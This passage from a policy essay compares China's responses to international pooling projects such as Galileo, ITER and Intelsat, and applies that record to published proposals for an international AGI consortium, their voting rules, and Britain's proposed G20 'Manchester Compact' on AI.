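China began BeiDou long before Europe pushed it aside in Galileo. It started the programme in 1994, launched the first two satellites in 2000, and began the second, regional generation in 2004, the same year that it joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking. China was therefore building its own system while it was a partner in Europe's. Losing its role in Galileo may have influenced the global generation, which China began in 2009, but Chinese planners already saw the earlier generations as steps towards a larger system.

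Access does not explain BeiDou well either. The United States offers GPS signals free to civilian users everywhere, so China, like Europe, could already navigate by satellite. But neither controlled the signals, which Washington could degrade or deny in a war. In the comparison above, this lack of control makes W large even when A is small. It also explains why the EU spent billions on Galileo even though most of its members are American allies.

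### China's membership of ITER

ITER is a capability-pooling club that is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, and China has been a member since the start of construction. China entered the negotiations in 2003 and signed the agreement in November 2006 with the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays almost half of the construction costs and each of the others about 9 per cent, mostly by supplying components. Every member has access to the results.

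The project was easier to join than the ISS or Galileo for two reasons. It was very expensive, so the partners had reason to welcome another contributor. Nobody expected a commercial or military advantage from it for decades, so the partners had little to lose by sharing the results with a rival.

Joining ITER did not make a national programme unnecessary for China either, and it has kept building its own machines. It had approved an experimental reactor, EAST, in 1998 and first operated it in September 2006, two months before it signed the ITER agreement. It has since begun building a larger one, BEST, in the same city, Hefei. These projects do not replace ITER, and Chinese scientists can use what they learn from the national projects in ITER and the reverse.

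### Intelsat and Intersputnik

The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a worldwide communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* proposes it as a precedent for AI. A member's votes depended on how much it invested in the system and used it. This resembles Buchanan's idea that people should pay for a shared good according to how much they value it, but it also gave control to the largest user.

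Intelsat's founders invited the Soviet Union in 1964, but according to the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), it would have had 0.5 per cent of the votes against 61 per cent for the United States. Soviet officials objected to this and to Intelsat's goal of a "single" global system, which they saw as hostile to their own Molniya satellites. They also objected that members had to belong to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a rule that excluded China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam.

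The Soviet Union launched its first Molniya satellite in April 1965 and proposed an international system of its own, Intersputnik, two years later. Its sponsors promised each country one vote and invited every nation to join. They presented the plan at a UN conference in Vienna in August 1968, just as Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, which undermined their talk of equality. Nine communist countries signed the final agreement in November 1971.

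By May 1972 Intelsat had 83 members, seven working satellites and more than 50 ground stations, while Intersputnik was still testing a prototype. The CIA expected Intersputnik to remain a regional network, mainly for exchanging television programmes and improving the Warsaw Pact's military communications. Molniya satellites covered only the northern hemisphere well, so they could not serve most of Africa or South America. The CIA also doubted that equal votes would mean much, since only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites.

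In the Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House official recommended that the United States refuse to launch any communications satellite whose use would conflict with Intelsat's objectives. He was thinking of Canada and of France, which was planning the Symphonie satellite with West Germany. He admitted that the United States could not prevent the Soviet Union from launching Intersputnik and sharing it with anyone who wished to join. The policy could hold back American allies but not the Soviet Union, which had its own rockets.

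Even US allies did not depend on American rockets for long. The United States launched Symphonie in December 1974, but only on condition that its owners did not use it commercially. By then European governments, which were members of Intelsat throughout, had agreed to build their own rocket, Ariane, partly to escape such conditions. It first flew in 1979. The launch restrictions delayed a competitor to Intelsat, but they also gave Europe a reason to build its own launcher.

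Intersputnik did not replace Intelsat even for its own members. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to use Intelsat satellites alongside its own for the emergency hotline to Washington. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, an extract from a 1989 report for a US Senate committee, states that in 1985 the Soviet Union discussed joining Intelsat and signed a memorandum on using more of Intelsat's network as a non-member. The extract also states that the Soviet Union, East Germany and North Korea were the only ITU members that had not joined Intelsat. The Treaty Database's list of parties to the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* contradicts this, because Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria, Mongolia and Cuba all joined later.

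The Soviet Union joined Intelsat in May 1991. Most of Intersputnik's other founders followed during the 1990s, and Cuba joined last, in 2000. Intersputnik survived and had 25 member states in 2026. Building a rival in 1971 therefore did not prevent its founders from joining Intelsat a generation later, after the political conflict behind the split had ended.

### China's entry into Intelsat

The ITU rule kept China out of Intelsat until the union recognised the government in Beijing in 1972. Beijing did not join at once, probably because the government in Taiwan held a seat under the name of China. Taiwan's withdrawal took effect on 10 December 1976, according to the United Nations treaty series, and Beijing acceded on 16 August 1977. It declared Taiwan's earlier signatures "illegal and null and void". The timing suggests that the dispute over who represented China mattered more than any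 objection to Intelsat itself.

China never joined Intersputnik during the years it was outside Intelsat. It had quarrelled bitterly with the Soviet Union since the early 1960s, and a network that Moscow controlled was no more attractive to it than one that Washington led. A country excluded from one club may be just as reluctant to join the rival club.

China gained access to a working global network seven years before it had its own operational communications satellite in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. It launched its first such satellite in April 1984, under a programme that dated from the 1970s. As in fusion and navigation, China used the shared system and also built its own.

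### Purpose, capacity or the offer of a seat

| Project and outsider | Was a seat on offer? | The outsider's own programme | What the outsider did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS, China | No | Approved in 1992, before the ISS agreement | Built its own station |
| Galileo, China | Yes in 2003, but its role shrank from 2006 | Begun in 1994 | Joined, and built its own system throughout |
| ITER, China | Yes | EAST approved in 1998 | Joined and kept building |
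| Intelsat, Soviet Union | Yes, with 0.5 per cent of the votes | First Molniya launched in 1965 | Refused, founded a rival, joined in 1991 |
| Intelsat, China | Not at first | Under way in the 1970s | Joined in 1977 and built its own satellites |

Purpose best explains why outsiders responded differently to the pooling projects and the export control regimes. In all five pooling projects the outsider built a capability of its own, while none of the four regimes led China to found a rival. A space station or a satellite network gives its owner something to use, whereas a second MTCR would only have given China more promises to keep. But purpose cannot explain the differences among the pooling projects, since all of them offered something of value.

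Technical capacity explains which countries build their own systems. Most countries that wanted satellite communications in the 1970s joined Intelsat because they had no other way to get them. The Soviet Union could refuse because it had rockets and satellites, and China could continue with BeiDou for the same reason. France and West Germany had to accept American conditions on their Symphonie satellites until Europe had a rocket. Capacity also affects what a club offers a country, as Russia's place on the ISS shows, so it is hard to separate the effect of capacity from the effect of the offer.

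China built its own system whether it had a full seat in the joint project, as in ITER, a shrinking one, as in Galileo, or none, as in the ISS. Having a seat made more difference to what else China did. In ITER, it has supplied components and shared results with countries it treats as rivals elsewhere, and it promised money to Galileo while it had a role there.

The early starting dates do not entirely rule out exclusion as a cause. Chinese leaders approved the space programme in 1992, three years after Tiananmen, when the United States had sanctions on satellite exports to China and CoCom still existed. They had good reason to expect that nobody would invite them to share a space station. A government that builds because it expects exclusion will start its programme before anyone refuses it. Chinese planning documents from the early 1990s might show whether China built for this reason.

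Five cases are also a narrow test. Four of them concern space, where most technologies have military uses and a great power would want its own anyway. All five are famous projects that countries completed. Governments that tried to build a rival, failed and quietly gave up are much harder to find, so the table probably makes building a rival look easier than it is.

The terms of an offer to join can matter more than whether an offer is made. The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat in 1964 with 0.5% of the votes, but it chose to build a much smaller network that it controlled.

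## What the record implies for an AGI consortium

Four published proposals for governing AGI range from excluding China to giving it joint leadership. No government has adopted any of them, and all four are presented as drafts for discussion. They can be compared with the export control record because each specifies who could join, who would control the technology and what would happen to non-members.

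### Four proposals and their terms for China

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, with nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need its permission to train any model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations).

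MacAskill's draft treaty invites China to join later, but not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese entry more likely. Countries that stay outside but stop training the most advanced models would be "in good standing". They could buy access to the project's models, and they would receive a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would cut all other countries out of AI-related trade and might stop selling them chips.

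Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes two linked clubs. The first, a Secure Chips Agreement, would let only states that regulate advanced AI and accept international monitoring import the best chips. A state that did not qualify could comply later and ask the members to reassess it. Belfield argues that this would treat China better than current American export controls, which offer it no such path. The second club would be a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies to train the most advanced models. Belfield calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of the risk of espionage and theft.

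*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on company law instead of a new international organisation. One or more companies, probably American, would build AGI, and investors everywhere could buy shares. Bostrom would encourage rival governments to invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. But some shares would carry more votes than others. In his illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has 1,000. The company might sell the classes with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

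Suppose the company issued 90 class A shares, nine class B and one class C (the quantities are invented). Chinese investors who bought 20 class A shares would receive 20 per cent of the profits but cast less than 2 per cent of the votes (20 of 1,180).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Owners could keep more than 16 top-end chips together only in monitored facilities. Members would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. They would withhold chips from countries outside the coalition, and could go beyond sanctions to disrupt a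 dangerous project. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

| Proposal | Restraint | Denial | Pooling | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Members and countries in good standing stop separate frontier training | Other countries lose AI trade and perhaps chips | Shared models, profits and data centres | Later member with a minority of votes |
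| Belfield's chip agreement | Members regulate frontier AI and accept monitoring | No advanced chips for states that do not comply | None | No chips until it complies |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Common testing and security standards | Keeps adversaries from the best chips | Shared computing and models | Outside, but may receive safety information |
| Bostrom | A framework for responsible AI | Washington keeps its export controls | Shared profits and some votes | Minority investor |
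| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training and research | Chips withheld from countries outside | None at first | Joint leader |

All five arrangements in the table combine restraint with denial, and three of them add pooling. China could welcome the safety rules in MacAskill's treaty and still see the project as an attempt to hold it back.

### Two inferences from the record

China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group gives some reason to hope that it would join an AGI consortium. China copied the group's lists before it was a member and offered to adopt full-scope safeguards as part of its bid to join. It also shared the members' fear of more nuclear-armed states. An AGI consortium could appeal to a similar fear. If a company loses control of an AI system, or terrorists use one to design a pathogen, China could suffer whether the system is American or Chinese. Rules against such outcomes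 would serve China even if other governments wrote them, and membership would give it a say in later changes.

Chinese officials already endorse this aim. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Chinese authorities had published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework the day before. Later that month, Guo welcomed a new government dialogue on AI with the United States but said the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). China gave up little by making these statements, but they do suggest that it objects less to common safety rules than to having a small group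 write them.

The pessimistic inference is that a consortium seeking a decisive lead over China could offer it profits, limited access or a junior seat, but not equal access to the technology, because sharing everything would end the lead. When China joined the NSG, by contrast, the other suppliers gained, because China could no longer freely supply buyers they had refused. MacAskill wants the project to be decisively ahead so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and Belfield expects an allied lead to reduce the pressure to cut corners. China would have to trust that the members wanted their lead for these reasons, while the same governments denied it advanced chips.

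*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, as an attempt to cement American dominance. That work concludes that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The superpowers agreed on the NPT two decades later, when each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

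China could also respond more forcefully than it did over satellites or space stations. Belfield thinks that a rival with no hope of winning the race could accept American dominance, negotiate, or turn to coercion, such as cyberattacks or threats to bomb data centres. He argues that an allied project would alarm a rival less than a purely American one, because Washington would be unlikely to persuade so many partners to join a surprise attack and keep it secret. This is plausible, but it addresses only the fear of sudden attack, and China might worry just as much about falling permanently behind.

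China has also founded an international body for AI, something it never did for export controls. Chinese officials say the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is meant to make AI technology and services more accessible to developing countries. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reports that Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, warned at a training workshop in September 2026 of conflict and instability if individual countries and a handful of companies monopolised AI. The following month China invited more countries to join the organization, according to People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

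These descriptions don't suggest that the organisation will build AGI or write export controls, so it is not yet a rival to a consortium. But it gives China partners that Beijing could later ask to share computing power or models. Washington seems to see some competition. In August a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American plan to tell members of a US-backed AI partnership that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". A spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that China opposed dividing countries into camps over AI, according to People's Daily's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

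Bostrom's shares are the most direct answer to the pessimistic inference, because they would give Chinese investors and officials something to lose if the American project failed. But he doubts they would be enough. He thinks China might run its own project even if it had invested heavily in an American one and trusted Washington to respect its property, because it would still fear depending on foreign technology. He thinks the shares might at most make China's project smaller or less urgent.

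### How closely AI in 2026 resembles the nuclear trade in 2004

The comparison is weakest on what China would have to give up. In 2004 the NSG's rules restricted China's sales but did not limit its nuclear arsenal. MacAskill's treaty and Scher and colleagues' agreement would both limit what Chinese laboratories could build at home. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. That is already four times their proposed limit, but 1/250 of MacAskill's.

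China also has more to give up than it did a few years ago. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese company released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training). In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in Chinese state media, Chen and Gu (2026) call it the largest open-source model in the world by parameter count. Size is a poor guide to ability, but Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That makes China worth inviting to a consortium, but also better able to refuse.

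A consortium modeled more closely on the NSG would restrict what members sold or released to others, but not their own research. China and the United States might both accept such a club more readily. But it would do little to prevent the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues, a leading country building superintelligence itself.

AI software is also much harder to control than a reactor. China took years to build each reactor in Pakistan, which gave other suppliers time to object, and inspectors could visit the finished plant. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and no government can recall the copies. Hatz points out that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

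But the physical supply chain for AI is narrower than the nuclear one. Belfield reports that each dual-use item controlled by the NSG has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A few governments could therefore withhold chips more easily than the NSG's members could withhold nuclear equipment. This makes the NSG a stronger precedent for denying technology, which needs only the suppliers' agreement. The narrow supply chain helps less with restraint by China, whose laboratories already have chips and can share models without shipping anything.

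In 2004 China wanted American reactors, and Washington could refuse licences if China broke its promises. Access to advanced chips could work the same way in an AGI consortium, and Belfield treats it as the main reason to join. Each generation of chips is soon out of date, so members would have to keep buying, and suppliers could stop selling to any member that broke the rules.

Reactor sales made American companies richer without threatening an American lead, but every advanced chip sold to China would help it catch up with the consortium. China would also have reason to doubt a promise of chips, because the United States began restricting nuclear technology transfers to it in 2018 even though it was an NSG member. Such a promise would need stronger guarantees, which Washington would probably be reluctant to provide.

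Relations with Washington are also less favourable than in 2004, when the US administration supported China's bid to join the NSG after years of encouraging it. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments extended their trade truce by two months and agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded that neither side intended to slow down. Washington also sanctioned Chinese companies in April 2004, a month before the NSG admitted China, so the two countries can disagree sharply and still cooperate on a particular danger. But in 2004 the United States was not trying to stay ahead of China in civil nuclear power.

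China would also have much less time to qualify for an AGI consortium. It applied to the NSG nine years after the United States suggested that it join a nuclear supplier group. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for nine years, the computing needed would fall almost 20,000-fold. A consortium could not wait that long for China to learn its rules, write them into law and build a record of following them.

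Hatz finds two further differences in the literature. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Governments also do not yet share a view of AI's dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still thinks the nuclear comparison is useful, partly because it can show what will not work. The NSG is a better guide to how China might respond to common AI safety rules than to how it would respond to an AI project that could leave it permanently behind.

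### Design choices and the objections to them

#### Separating safety rules from shared capability

Governments could put safety rules in one agreement, which China could join, and joint development in a separate one. China has accepted restraint more readily when that did not require countries to trust each other with shared technology. Belfield's proposals partly follow this design. The allied partnership he proposes would exclude China, but it could show outsiders redacted risk assessments and become the main site for monitoring under an arms control agreement.

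The most important safety rule may be a limit on training, but such a limit also affects who leads. If everyone stops training when China is six months behind, China may stay behind. A limit that applied only to countries outside the consortium would be worse, since members could move further ahead. Separation should therefore work better for reporting accidents, testing models and preventing theft than for limiting training. Members would also lose leverage under separation, because they could no longer demand better safety in return for access to the shared technology.

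#### Publishing rules that outsiders can adopt

China copied most of the MTCR's missile list without being a member, and Medeiros found that China regulated exports more readily when its commitments were precise. A consortium could publish equally precise rules, such as which AI incidents a company must report and how soon, or which tests a model must pass before release. China could then adopt them without applying to join or admitting that a Western club had written them.

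AI safety rules would rest on weaker knowledge than export control lists, which describe equipment that engineers understand well. A government could therefore follow every published rule and still release a dangerous model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". It found no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

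Numerical limits also become outdated quickly. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP could produce a model that would take 10²⁴ FLOP today. Companies could then match the most capable models that Scher and colleagues would allow, while using too little computing to be monitored under their proposal. Members would have to lower the limits repeatedly, and an outsider that had copied the old limits would have no vote on the new ones. Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly to keep the limits from becoming outdated, but outsiders would find a research ban much harder to check than a missile list.

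#### Stating the conditions of entry

China's application to the MTCR stalled partly because members disagreed over whether a candidate merely needed export controls or needed "effective" ones. A consortium could avoid this by publishing tests that an inspector can apply, such as whether a government has declared its large data centres and let monitors check how they use their chips. It could also set a date for a decision and require members to give their reasons for refusing.

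MacAskill's draft is clearer than the MTCR's criteria, but members could still apply it for political reasons. A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not exceeded the training limit without permission and has not engaged in cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Britain, one of his proposed founding members, already regards China as its most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). China denies the accusation. Under the draft, members could vote that China was not in good standing, and could also refuse it membership even if it was willing to invest and follow the rules.

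The argument for keeping this discretion is that no written test can anticipate everything. A country could pass every inspection while secretly planning to steal the project's models, and members bound by fixed criteria would have to admit it. China's reactor sales to Pakistan also show that a state can interpret a rule in ways the other members never intended. Governments that want some discretion could keep it for decisions about access to the shared models and use fixed criteria for admission to the safety agreement, where a bad decision would do them less harm.

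#### Choosing voting rules that survive a rival's admission

The consensus rule has let Russia block new controls since 2022, so a consortium that might admit China needs a different voting rule. MacAskill's draft uses weighted votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent together, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

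Even if China bought the whole 23 per cent, it could not block anything by itself, because the founders together would have 67 per cent, just above the two-thirds they need. But if one of the smaller founders disagreed, the others would probably need votes from outside the founding group, which would give China some influence. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this arrangement is meant to give countries other than the United States a real say over a few decisions while letting Washington run the project day to day.

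A rule that protects the members so well gives China little reason to join. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members had to raise that sum, a 23 per cent share would cost China $230 billion. China would also have to stop its own frontier training, and it would not gain a veto. The Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat, where its voting terms would have been worse but much less was at stake.

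Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach. They would make the United States and China the first two members of an executive council, to limit how many governments must agree to rule changes. The council seat gives China a strong reason to take part, but if the two countries stop cooperating, neither may be able to tighten the limits as technology improves.

As a compromise, the limits could tighten automatically on a schedule unless members voted to stop the tightening. One hostile member could then slow new decisions but not freeze the existing policy. However, members would have to agree on the schedule in advance, and nobody can predict AI progress well enough to be sure that the schedule would suit conditions several years later.

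### Britain's offer of a Manchester Compact

A current British proposal will test some of these ideas. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
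- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Britain's proposal is mainly a restraint-type offer, though governments would restrain their own AI developers instead of their exports. Britain has not proposed a shared AGI project or asked countries to withhold chips from anyone, and China would not need to apply to join. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would give them some ability to test models without giving them the models.

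The compact therefore avoids giving China its strongest reason to refuse. It also fits what Chinese officials have said about keeping AI under control. But China wants new rules on AI-related cyber risks to come from the United Nations. In early November its foreign ministry said that British accusations of Chinese hacking would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety. China could accept the compact's principles and still dispute Britain's right to lead the process.

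Washington may be just as difficult. In September a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Britain could try to meet this objection by seeking agreement on standards without a new organisation, much as the export control regimes work through national authorities. Independent checks would then depend on each government's willingness to let experts into its companies.

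Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government can argue that companies might otherwise move to countries with looser rules. But it would be asking other states to consider standards it had not yet made binding on its own developers. The export control regimes, by contrast, expect a candidate to have laws in place before it joins.

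The compact could also become narrower during negotiations. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, says Burnham wants to unite rich countries around common standards, and calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". If Britain settled for its allies' signatures, China would again face rules written by a Western group. China could still copy those rules, as it did with the missile rules, provided the allies did not also make compliance a condition for buying chips.

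Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The standards due before Miami will give an earlier indication of whether the offer is precise enough for China to adopt. A requirement to report specified incidents or admit outside testers would reveal more about what China and the United States are prepared to accept than a general promise of human control, which every government could easily sign.
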